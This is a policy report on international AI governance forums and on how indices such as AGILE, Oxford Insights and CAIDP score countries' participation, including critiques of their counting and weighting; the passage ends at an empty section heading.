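# Participation in international AI governance forums: how it is counted and what it achieves

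## The forums and what joining each one requires

International AI governance forums are the bodies, meeting series and processes in which governments, sometimes with companies, discuss or set rules for artificial intelligence. They include a yearly United Nations meeting open to every member state, a series of summits, organisations that charge membership dues, a network of government testing institutes, a committee that writes technical standards, and a human-rights treaty. *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023), a survey by the human-rights and digital-policy organisation Global Partners Digital, reported more than 50 active initiatives. Nearly a quarter had begun inside the UN system. Only two aimed at binding rules across borders: the human-rights treaty, which the Council of Europe was still negotiating, and the European Union's AI Act.

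Several indices treat participation in such forums as evidence of a country's commitment to responsible AI and convert it into a score. Participation here means any recorded involvement, whether attending, endorsing a text, holding membership, contributing staff or technical work, or ratifying a treaty. These acts involve very different obligations. Attending a two-day meeting in Geneva creates no new duties for a country, whereas a state bound by the Council of Europe's treaty must set up independent oversight at home and report to the other parties within two years. It is therefore most useful to sort the forums by what they require of participants.

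### Attending a meeting

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. According to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, its purpose is to exchange good practice, share national experience and build common approaches. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, a notice from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, lists all UN member states and observers, international organisations, companies, universities and campaign groups as eligible to attend. Non-governmental bodies need accreditation, and nobody may attend purely as a private person.

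The first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations counted more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and six heads of state or government. The written result is a summary by the two co-chairs. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026), it covers the main discussions and the points on which views were converging. Delegations do not have to carry out anything afterwards, so there is no compliance to check. A government that skips the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, loses only its chance to speak there.

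AI summits are by invitation, and each host government draws up its own guest list. The series began in Britain in 2023 and has since moved from host to host. Global Partners Digital found that the organisers of the British summit invited only a handful of civil society organisations. Most confirmed participants were industry leaders and officials from richer countries, with China as a disputed exception. A summit usually ends with a declaration, which governments can attend without endorsing, as the United States and Britain did with the 2025 Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI.

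### Endorsing principles, or letting a text pass

An endorsement is public support for a text that creates no legal duty. The best-known text of this kind is the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024. Countries outside the OECD can also adhere to it. In 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed principles drawn from the Recommendation, but the G20 has no permanent secretariat that could follow up. Companies can endorse texts too. Both governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security on 9 November 2026.

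Adoption by consensus requires even less of an individual government. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, when it had 193 member states. The UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broader text on digital cooperation, in September 2024. In both cases a delegation took part by not objecting. A government that negotiated every paragraph therefore has the same entry in the record as one whose delegate stayed silent, and an observer can learn very little about any country from a list of adopters this long.

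UNESCO's constitution requires members to put recommendations before their competent national authorities and report on what they did with them, but there is no penalty for a thin report. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) judges that the UN's own current AI initiatives cannot produce binding regulation, and notes that no discussion of a UN treaty is under way.

### Joining an organisation

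Members pay dues, attend meetings and have a vote. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) started in 2020 with fifteen founding members and merged with the OECD's own AI work in July 2024. According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, its members are now 46 countries and the European Union. A new applicant must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, show a "proactive role" in responsible AI at home and abroad, show that it can nominate knowledgeable experts, and pay EUR 20,000 a year. Existing members admit newcomers by consensus, so any one of them can block an application.

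Any government can afford that fee, so the veto is the real barrier to joining. Members sit in a plenary that meets twice a year, approves the work programme and endorses policy papers. They can also draw on more than 500 experts. The OECD asks members to "meet and sustain" the entry conditions, but its published conditions do not specify who checks that members keep meeting them or what happens if one stops.

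The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a Chinese initiative with headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) that signing made these countries founding members. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) put the total at 38 in November.

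The term "founding member" overstates a state's commitment at this stage. The agreement takes effect only after three states have ratified it. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, and EconoTimes reported that China was the first of the 38 founders to do so. At that point, the other founders had signed the agreement but were not yet bound by it.

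According to Magliveras's article-by-article review of the agreement, any state may apply without meeting any criteria, and a Council of the members approves applications. The Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of the membership. Members pay annual contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, and can leave on a year's notice. If the organisation had three members, two would make a quorum, and Magliveras warns that a single favourable vote could then carry a decision. That could happen only if the other member abstained, since two-thirds of two votes is more than one. More seriously, he worries that if few states ratify, a world organisation would have the working membership of a bilateral deal.

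Apart from paying dues, his account describes no duty that a member could be caught neglecting. The organisation has a Council and a Secretariat but no inspectorate. Its functions include aligning members' governance rules and technical standards, so members could create firmer duties later. Brazil and Serbia belong to GPAI and have also signed the WAICO agreement.

### Contributing technical staff

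Participants in technical forums contribute mainly specialists' working time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network") links AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. It dates from 2024 and originally had "AI Safety Institutes" in its title. Members changed the name at a meeting in San Diego, where Britain also became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's institute, AISI, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, home to several of the world's leading AI companies, is not a member.

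Members write and compare testing methods. In 2026 they completed a first guide to good practice for outside evaluators, and the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes each wrote a paper on an open question in testing. All of this is advice, and an institute that contributes nothing breaks no rule. However, the group has only ten members, so the others will notice.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) is the committee that writes international technical standards for AI. Its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), describes it as a joint body of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, and company engineers usually take part through these bodies. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating members, which vote, and 16 observing members, which follow the work and may comment. SC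 42 also has formal links with outside organisations. ISO now lists 25 with broader access, including the OECD, UNESCO and the European Commission, and three more, including the European Parliament, that take part only in working groups.

SC 42 is unusual in having a rule against inactive members. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the procedural rules of its two parent organisations, a participating member that persistently fails to vote or contribute drops to observer status. The sanction is mild and concerns only the member's work inside the committee, so a country can participate fully without requiring any company to follow the resulting standards.

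### Ratifying a treaty

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only treaty among these forums that sets rules for how governments treat AI. The Council's member states, the non-member states that helped draft the treaty, and the EU may sign it. Any other state can join only once the treaty is in force, and only if every existing party agrees to invite it.

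Signing a treaty states an intent to join it, but only ratification makes a state a party, bound by the treaty. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories to its AI convention after Albania signed on 15 June 2026. As of October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database, in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed one ratification, by the EU, at a ceremony the Council of Europe (2026) dated to 15 May. (Magliveras, writing in August, missed it and counted none.) The other twenty signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, had not ratified.

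The treaty enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts toward the five, but the EU is not a member state, so at least four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states.

The treaty text, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, sets out the duties that would then apply. Each party must adopt or maintain measures that give effect to the treaty and name at least one independent body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance. Each party must also report to a conference of all the parties within two years and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations. If two parties disagree about what the treaty means, they negotiate or choose another peaceful method. The conference may restrict a party's role in its work, but only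 for a serious breach of the Council of Europe's basic commitments on human rights and the rule of law, and failing to submit a report on AI is very unlikely to qualify. A party can leave on a little over three months' notice, which is quicker than leaving WAICO.

### The forums side by side

| Forum | Act | Who may join, who decides | Duty afterwards | Who checks, and what follows inaction | Size and date |
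|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Attending | All UN members and observers; accredited organisations | None | Nobody; nothing | United Nations: 163 country delegations, July 2026 |
| AI summits | Attending; separately, endorsing | The host invites; each guest decides whether to endorse | None from attending; a political promise from endorsing | No standing body; at most criticism | No fixed membership |
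| OECD Recommendation | Endorsing | OECD members and other willing states | A political promise to follow the principles | The OECD tracks policies; no penalty | Text of 2019, revised 2024 |
| G20 AI principles | Endorsing | G20 members, by consensus | A political promise | No permanent secretariat; nothing | Text of 2019 |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Adopting by consensus | UNESCO members | Put the text before national authorities; report | UNESCO collects reports; no penalty | 193 member states, November 2021 |
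| Global Digital Compact | Adopting by consensus | UN members | A political promise | The General Assembly reviews progress; no penalty | Text of September 2024 |
| GPAI | Membership | States that meet three conditions; members decide by consensus | EUR 20,000 a year; keep meeting the conditions | No named reviewer or penalty | OECD: 46 countries and the EU |
| WAICO | Membership | Any state; the Council approves | Annual contributions, once in force | No inspectorate | EconoTimes: 38 founding members, one ratification, November 2026 |
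| The Network | Contributing staff | Government institutes that test AI | None in law; technical work by custom | Fellow members; loss of standing | AISI: ten members, 2026 |
| SC 42 | Contributing staff | National standards bodies | Vote and contribute | ISO and IEC; demotion to observer | ISO: 31 participating, 16 observing, December 2020 |
| Council of Europe treaty | Ratifying | Council members, states that helped draft it, the EU; others by unanimous invitation | National measures, independent oversight, regular reports | National bodies and the conference of parties; recommendations | Overheid.nl: 21 signatories, one ratification, October 2026 |

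Forums lower in the table impose heavier duties and mostly have fewer participants, but the penalties barely change. A standards committee imposes the firmest automatic consequence, and even the treaty relies on reports, recommendations and the parties' own supervisors.

### Four things a forum can produce

A forum may work well on its own terms without changing what AI companies do. Whether that counts as failure depends on what its members set out to produce, and the word "standard" can refer to different things. The OECD describes its 2019 principles as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, while SC 42 publishes technical documents that are also called standards. Here, "coordinated safety standard" has the narrower meaning of a requirement on testing, risk thresholds, safeguards or reporting that several countries share or recognise and that changes what developers do.

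Five countries would have a coordinated safety standard if each required companies to test, before release, whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, each accepted the others' test results, and a company held back a model because of those results. If only one country required the test, the rule would not be coordinated. If every company already ran the test in the same way and acted on the results, the shared rule would change nothing, at least for the moment. An SC 42 document becomes part of such a standard only when a regulator or a large customer requires it.

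Some of what forums produce is shared vocabulary, meaning agreement to use the same words for the same things. The Council of Europe's treaty, for example, opens with a definition of an AI system. Shared definitions are useful because two governments that both endorse "AI safety" may otherwise have agreed on little. Global Partners Digital found that "safety" at the 2023 British summit referred to advanced systems escaping human control, while for the Partnership on AI, an industry-led group, it covered harms already under way, such as discrimination and surveillance.

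Shared evidence is a common account of what AI systems can do and what harm they cause, though it does not necessarily oblige anyone to act. The UN now has a scientific panel of 40 experts for this purpose, according to the OECD, and the panel's preliminary report was on the programme in Geneva. The Network's guide to testing also counts as shared evidence, because its main effect should be to make different institutes' results comparable.

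Shared principles are general aims, such as transparency or accountability, and they can remain general even when a treaty makes them legally binding. The Council of Europe's treaty, for example, requires each party to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". Two parties could meet that requirement with quite different laws, and a developer could not tell from it whether to test a model before release. A coordinated safety standard needs to be fairly precise, but it may need less legal force than lawyers tend to expect if companies have commercial reasons to comply.

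### From joining to conduct

When participation does lead to safer practice, the usual path has five steps.

1. A government or company joins, in one of the ways above.
2. The participants agree a text precise enough to act on.
3. Someone with authority over developers turns the text into a requirement, through a law, a regulator's rule or a purchasing contract.
4. Someone other than the developer checks, with enough access to find a breach and some means of making it costly.
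5. A developer does something it would otherwise not have done: it runs an extra test, delays a release or reports an incident.

The evidence gets scarcer at each step. Joining leaves a public record within hours, in attendance lists and treaty tables, so counts of participation measure this first step. Laws are also public, but tracing a clause in a statute back to a particular forum takes work. Inspections are often confidential. The last step requires a judgement about what the developer would have done anyway, which no register records.

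The steps do not always come in this order. When the EU ratified the Council of Europe's treaty in May 2026, it declared that it would meet the treaty's obligations on private companies through its AI Act, which it had passed in 2024. The ratification was a serious commitment, but a reader who saw it in a table of treaty actions and credited the treaty with the EU's rules for companies would have cause and effect backwards. Steps can also be skipped. If a testing firm adopts the Network's guide because it is good, the firm's conduct changes without any law.

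Even if a state ratifies the Council of Europe's AI treaty, legislates, inspects and reports on time, the treaty may not cover the activity that worries people most. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) could still train its next system largely outside the treaty's scope. The treaty does not cover national defence, lets parties leave out activities that protect their national security, and mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use. For private companies, each party chooses between applying the treaty's principles directly and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the principles directly, and Ukraine that it will take other measures.

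## How participation is counted

The most quoted count of who has joined international AI forums comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The group picked seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and checked which countries had joined each one. Seven countries had joined all seven, and 118 had joined none.

### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

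The seven initiatives were:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the British AI summit (2023)
- the ministerial declaration from the AI summit in Seoul (2024)

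Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were in all seven initiatives. Another 68 countries were in some but not all, and most of these had joined only one (21 countries) or two (23). The average UN member was in about one.

The advisory body uses the word "party" much more loosely than treaty lawyers do. It counted a country as a party if the country had endorsed the relevant text or, for the Council of Europe, had helped draft one. It left out purely regional initiatives, and it did not count a country as a party to an initiative merely because the European Union or the African Union had joined.

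The 118 absent countries were mostly in the global South. They included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only one of the 23 Eastern European countries was absent, and none of the 29 in the Western European and Others group. The Council of Europe's drafting group probably explains much of the contrast, since nearly every European state belongs to the Council.

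The sample also left out the UN's own texts, and this omission affects the result more than any other choice. The texts are UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024.

### Recounting with a different basket

If the UNESCO Recommendation were added as an eighth initiative, and adopting it by consensus counted as taking part, the number of countries in none of the initiatives would fall from 118 to zero. The only UN members outside UNESCO when it adopted the Recommendation were the United States, Israel and Liechtenstein. All three belong to the Western group, whose members each took part in at least one of the original seven initiatives.

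Adding WAICO has a smaller effect, which depends on whether founding members count or only those that have ratified. Of the 38 founding members, China and Brazil were never among the 118 countries in no forum, because both belong to the G20. Even if the other 36 were all among the 118, 82 countries would still be in no forum. If only ratification counts, the figure stays at 118, because only China had ratified.

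Counting attendance at the UN Global Dialogue as participation would cut the number of countries that take part in none of the forums from 118 to about 30 at most. The meeting had 163 countries represented, so about 30 UN members were absent.

| Basket | Countries in none of it |
|---|---|
| The original seven | 118 |
| Without the G7 statement | 118 |
| With WAICO, counting ratification | 118 |
| With WAICO, counting signature | 82 at the lowest |
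| With attendance at the UN Global Dialogue | About 30 at most |
| With the UNESCO Recommendation | 0 |

The other headline figure, the seven countries that joined every initiative, depends just as much on which initiatives are counted. Those countries are the G7, and one of the seven initiatives is a G7 statement, so no other country could have joined all seven. Two more countries had joined six, and the one they lacked must be the G7 statement. If that statement were left out, nine countries would have joined every initiative.

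The advisory body wanted to show that "whole parts of the world" had been left out of the conversation, and it was recommending a UN policy dialogue to bring them in. It therefore made sense for its count to exclude texts that every UN member adopts together. The figure of 118 is good evidence about who had a place in the smaller groups. But several of those groups choose their own members or guests, so the figure is weak evidence about how seriously any of the 118 governments takes AI.

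Indices use the same kind of record to judge countries rather than forums, so a country loses points for being absent.

### How the AGILE Index turns signatures into points

The index with the most openly documented participation score comes from four Chinese research institutes. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scored 40 countries on 43 indicators, up from 14 countries and 39 indicators a year earlier. Yi Zeng, who leads the project, was a member of the UN advisory body.

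AGILE is a composite index, a score built by rescaling and averaging indicators. Its 43 indicators combine into 17 dimensions, the dimensions into four pillars, and the pillars into a total out of 100. The twelfth dimension, "Global AI Governance Engagement", measures international participation using two indicators.

Indicator D12.1 measures participation in nine texts and meetings, using the public record as of March 2025. Only three of the nine were also in the UN's set.

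| Text or meeting | Act | Also in the UN count |
|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Principles, 2019 | Endorsing | Yes |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Adopting by consensus | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Endorsing | Yes |
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | Endorsing | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Endorsing | Yes |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Endorsing | No |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Adopting by consensus | No |
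| First meeting of the Network, 2024 | Attending | No |
| 2025 Paris statement | Endorsing | No |

REAIM is a series of summits on military uses of AI, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, so two of the nine entries concern armed forces rather than the companies that build general-purpose models. The entries also differ greatly in size. The Network has ten members, while 64 nations signed the 2025 Paris statement, according to Yoder and Randolph (2025) in *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index*.

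Indicator D12.2 measures participation in technical standards. It is based on SC 42's list of participating members as of December 2024, which excludes observing members.

Zeng and colleagues found that all 40 countries had taken part in at least some of what the index covered, and that France, Japan and South Korea had taken part in all of it. Including the UN texts made the first finding almost inevitable. Only the United States and Israel had not adopted the UNESCO Recommendation, and only Russia had not adopted the Global Digital Compact, so these two texts do little except lower the scores of those three countries.

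Eligibility explains much of the second finding. A complete record requires membership of both the G20 and the Network. If the index counts only the Network's own members, seven countries are eligible: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom and the United States declined to endorse the 2025 Paris statement, so only five countries could have a complete record, and three of them did. Singapore is an active member of the Network but could not have a complete record because it is not in the G20.

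### The arithmetic of one more signature

Nine texts are not yet a score out of 100. The simpler of AGILE's two methods for rescaling uses this formula:

score = 25 × (x − mean) / σ + 50

Here x is the country's figure, the mean is the average across all countries, and σ measures how widely countries are spread around that average. A country at the average scores 50. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 100 become 100.

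Zeng and colleagues describe σ as "the statistical variance", but they almost certainly mean the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. A country two standard deviations above the average then scores 100, and a country two below scores 0. If σ were the variance, scores would depend on the unit of measurement, so counting patents in thousands instead of individually would change every country's score.

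Suppose the average country had joined six of the nine texts and meetings, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Both the average and the standard deviation are invented for illustration.

| Texts and meetings joined | Score |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0 |
| 4 | 17 |
| 5 | 33 |
| 6 | 50 |
| 7 | 67 |
| 8 | 83 |
| 9 | 100 |

A country with nine signatures gets 25 × 3 / 1.5 + 50, which is 100. A country with five gets 25 × (−1) / 1.5 + 50, or about 33. Each additional signature adds about 17 points, however long the text took to negotiate or approve. But the first three signatures add nothing, so a country with three would score the same as a country with none.

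A country's score also depends on how many texts other governments sign. If the standard deviation were 3 instead of 1.5, one more signature would add only about 8 points. If the average rose from six texts to seven while the spread stayed the same, a country with seven would drop from 67 to 50, so a fall in the score does not prove that a government has withdrawn from anything.

AGILE's second method, percentile-fit normalisation, is for data in which a few countries are far ahead of the rest. For example, the United States and China publish so many AI papers that applying the formula once would squeeze most other countries together near the bottom. AGILE therefore standardises the data, sets aside one band of scores, standardises what remains and repeats until there are four groups. It describes this as its treatment for raw data and uses the simple formula later, on the dimension scores.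 The actual scores for D12.1 may therefore follow a less even scale than the one in the example.

A signature adds very little to a country's total score. D12.1 is half of its dimension, the dimension is one of seven in its pillar, and the pillar is one of four, so the 17 points a signature adds to D12.1 become 17 ÷ 2 ÷ 7 ÷ 4, or about 0.3 of a point in the total. (AGILE also rescales the dimension scores, which would change this figure somewhat.) Going from the worst possible score on D12.1 to the best would add less than two points to the total. AGILE sorts countries into tiers with boundaries at 50 and 60, so signing could move a country into a higher tier only if it was already close to a boundary.

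For comparison, a comprehensive national AI law in force earns 100 points on one of three indicators in the legislation dimension. By the same arithmetic, that adds about 1.2 points to the total, the same as four signatures in the example. This ratio results from how many indicators share each heading, and Zeng and colleagues do not argue for it. Putting the nine texts under nine separate indicators would produce a quite different ratio.

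Participation carries little weight in the AGILE total, which is consistent with the most noticed change in the 2025 ranking, in which China overtook the United States for first place. The researchers attribute the American fall mainly to domestic law, specifically the repeal of an executive order on safe AI. A country's AGILE total is weak evidence of its international engagement because it mostly measures other things.

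### The Oxford Insights index

The *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, which Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) wrote for the consultancy Oxford Insights, covers far more countries (195) but is less open about how it counts participation. It measures how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". Its 69 indicators are grouped into six pillars, and international cooperation falls under Policy Capacity, along with a national AI policy and the resources behind it. The reasoning is that AI crosses borders, so a government that works with others is better placed to carry out its own plans.

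Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* describes this part of the pillar as engagement in "relevant international agreements". The Oxford Insights report does not list those agreements. Its regional chapters mention several candidates, such as Kenya's membership of the Network and Uruguay's signature of the Council of Europe treaty, without indicating whether either earned points.

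The report does not list the weights of its pillars, but they can be worked out from the published scores. France's published total of 80.81 matches the weighted sum of its scores for Policy Capacity (77.50, weighted at 10 per cent), AI Infrastructure (76.27, 25 per cent), Governance (90.00, 15 per cent), Public Sector Adoption (97.18, 15 per cent), Development and Diffusion (68.20, 25 per cent) and Resilience (88.63, 10 per cent). The same weights reproduce the totals for the United States, Britain, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Uruguay and Peru to within a hundredth of a point.

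The Policy Capacity pillar makes up a tenth of the total, and international cooperation is only part of that tenth. The pillar's scores also rise in uneven steps, with the lowest being 0, 4, 7.5, 8, 11.5 and 12. One would expect this pattern if researchers mostly recorded whether a country had something, rather than how much it had done.

Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the United Kingdom have the maximum score of 100 for Policy Capacity, the only pillar that covers international cooperation. Britain has the maximum even though it refused to endorse the 2025 Paris statement, a refusal that Iida and colleagues mention. In AGILE, the same refusal lowers Britain's participation score.

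The three countries with complete records in AGILE do less well on Oxford Insights' Policy Capacity pillar, where South Korea scores 96, France 77.5 and Japan 70. The pillar combines policy, funding and cooperation, so Japan may have lost its points on policy or funding rather than cooperation. Readers who want to assess cooperation alone would need the underlying dataset.

Governments can also influence what goes into the index. For the 2026 edition, Oxford Insights invited countries to submit evidence of their work. This should help researchers find documents they would otherwise miss, particularly from small states, but it also favours governments with staff to spare.

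### The Center for AI and Digital Policy's index

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and advocacy group, judges countries against democratic values. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) classes CAIDP's index under governance and responsibility, and the Oxford Insights index under development and adoption. This difference in purpose affects how much participation counts. Oxford Insights treats cooperation as one way a government gets benefits from AI, while endorsing certain texts is among the main things CAIDP measures.

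An earlier edition of *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* lists endorsement and implementation of the OECD and G20 principles "among the primary metrics" and takes its evidence from public sources. Zeng and colleagues, in a survey of rival indices, report that CAIDP has since added a metric on the Council of Europe treaty. Counting implementation as well as endorsement improves on a list of signatures, but someone has to judge what counts as implementing a principle as general as transparency.

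CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) ranked 80 countries, with Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom in the lead. All five belong to the OECD, whose members all endorse its principles, so differences in ranking among members must come from other parts of the assessment.

CAIDP also reported that 41 countries had endorsed the Council of Europe treaty in 2024, but the Council itself counted only 21 signatories in June 2026. CAIDP most likely credited each of the EU's 27 member states with the EU's signature, which would leave 14 other countries. This is defensible because the EU's obligations affect its members' law. But the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI gave countries no credit for EU membership alone. Under that rule, Germany would have to sign the treaty itself to be counted.

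| Source | Countries | International acts counted | Weight | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2024 | 193 | Endorsing six texts; helping to draft a treaty | None: a simple tally | Lists of endorsements |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2025 | 40 | Nine texts and meetings; participating membership of SC 42 | About 3.6% of the total, before rescaling | Public documents to March 2025; SC 42 list of December 2024 |
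| Iida and colleagues, 2025 edition | 195 | International cooperation, with no list of agreements | Part of a pillar worth 10% | Oxford Insights' research |
| CAIDP, 2025 | 80 | OECD and G20 principles; Council of Europe treaty | OECD and G20 principles are a primary metric | Public documents |

### Newer editions and newer indices

CAIDP published a 2026 edition of its index in three volumes. Other publishers also released indices in 2026, and they disagree about how much joining international forums should count.

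In July, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, working with Peking University, released an index that scores 46 countries on AI innovation. According to 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, "international cooperation and exchange" is one of the index's five top-level dimensions, and China ranked second in all five. If the five had equal weight, this dimension would make up a fifth of the total score, more than five times the share of AGILE's participation dimension. The announcement names the dimensions but not the indicators beneath them, so readers can't tell whether China ranked second because it signed declarations, wrote papers with foreign colleagues or did something else.

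Two other projects examine more closely what governments do at home. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), now in its second edition, combines evidence on national policies, civil society and wider conditions, and records signs of implementation as well as commitments. The OECD (2026) launched its own index in February, partly to track how far governments have implemented its AI Recommendation. A government that endorsed the Recommendation in 2019 and then did nothing would get full credit in a count of signatures but should score badly in an index of implementation.

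## What a participation score leaves out

A participation score that measured engagement would be higher for a country that helped write an international text and then acted on it than for a country that stayed away and did nothing. The negotiating records of the UNESCO Recommendation and the Global Digital Compact, two of the nine texts and meetings that AGILE counts, are detailed enough to test whether its score works this way. For both texts, the credit countries receive has little relation to the work they did.

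### Texts that nobody signed

Member states adopted the UNESCO Recommendation and the Global Digital Compact by consensus, and no country signed either text. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless write that all 40 countries in AGILE except the United States and Israel have signed the Recommendation, and that only Russia has not signed the Compact.

The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging declaration that the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024. Russia and a few other states proposed an amendment at the last minute. According to UN News' *Pact for the Future*, the amendment called for non-intervention in matters of national sovereignty and gave priority to talks between governments, which would have reduced the role of civil society and companies. The Republic of the Congo moved that the Assembly not consider it. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15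 abstentions, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote.

According to TASS's *UNGA member countries adopt Pact for the Future, despite Russia’s objection*, Russia recorded its objection in a statement by its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, who said that Russia was "distancing itself from the consensus" on the Pact and the Compact. Chequeado's *Pact for the future* (2024), an Argentine fact-check, confirmed with the UN that every member state, including Argentina, had adopted the Pact. Argentina's foreign minister then announced that his country had also dissociated itself from it.

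A consistent index could either credit every UN member with the Compact, because all of them adopted it, or withhold credit from both Russia and Argentina. AGILE covers both countries, but Zeng and colleagues name only Russia. Argentina's objection to the whole Pact would seem to cover its annexes, including the Compact, though Zeng and colleagues could reply that only Russia singled out the Compact.

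The American and Israeli "signatures" are missing for a different reason. Both countries left UNESCO at the end of 2018, so neither could adopt the Recommendation in 2021. The United States rejoined in 2023, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes the Recommendation as committing "all 194 Member States", which includes the United States. The United States is therefore credited with the Recommendation in one count but not in another, and the difference comes from a decision about UNESCO membership.

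A participation score also misses disagreement with texts adopted by consensus. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) lists Russian concerns about whistle-blower protection, the phrase "gender diversity" and the passages on assessing the ethical impact of AI systems, on which Russia formally reserved its position. AGILE credits Russia with the UNESCO text but not with the Compact. Russia did go further in New York, where it distanced itself from the whole Compact, but a yes-or-no entry records this difference of degree as opposite results.

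Adoption also reveals little about how states act at home. The Recommendation opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) points out that the member states include countries known to use AI for such surveillance.

### Equal credit for unequal work

UNESCO's members shared the work of negotiation very unevenly. UNESCO's director-general appointed 24 independent experts to write the first draft, and governments then had several chances to change it.

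| Stage | Countries taking part |
|---|---|
| Sending written comments on the draft, late 2020 | 48 member states |
| Attending the expert meetings, April and June 2021 | 102 member states |
| Sending experts to the working sessions between those meetings | 70 |
| Adopting the text, November 2021 | 193 member states |

Most of the detailed bargaining took place in the working sessions. Over 12 days and more than 40 hours, 130 experts went through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. A country that sent people to every session has the same entry in AGILE as one of the 91 member states that attended none of the expert meetings. The United States, which attended those meetings as an observer, gets no credit.

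### Scores that reward status

A country can score low simply because nobody invited it, and readers easily mistake this kind of absence for inaction. *Governance Gaps* (2025), from the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, repeats the UN figure of 118 countries but describes them as having neither put forward nor been bound by "any international AI policy instruments". The UN count does not support this claim, because it left out texts such as the UNESCO Recommendation.

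One remedy would be to score each country on the share of forums open to it that it joined. Suppose one country could join five of AGILE's nine entries and joined all five, while another could join all nine and joined seven. The second country scores higher on a simple tally, by seven to five, but the first scores higher on share, by 100 per cent to 78. This method needs records of which countries declined invitations, and summit hosts rarely publish those.

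Money and staff matter even when a forum is open to a country. Zeng and colleagues found that total AGILE scores generally rise with income per head. In the pillar that includes international participation, high-income countries average 58 points and the middle-income group averages 38. That pillar also covers national laws, strategies and standards, so participation accounts for only some of the gap.

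The Igarapé Institute's database of 734 AI policy initiatives, most of them national, is similarly skewed, with 74 per cent from high-income countries. Its breakdown of the rest looks mislabelled, because it lists three initiatives in total for upper-middle-income countries although China alone has 27. A government with two officials covering all of technology policy probably can't spare anyone for 12 days of working sessions on one UNESCO text, whereas one with a large digital ministry can.

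When a participation score correlates with national income, a reader cannot tell whether a low-scoring government lacks interest or staff. The score may still be accurate, since richer governments may really do more.

### The World Internet Conference's attempt to measure depth

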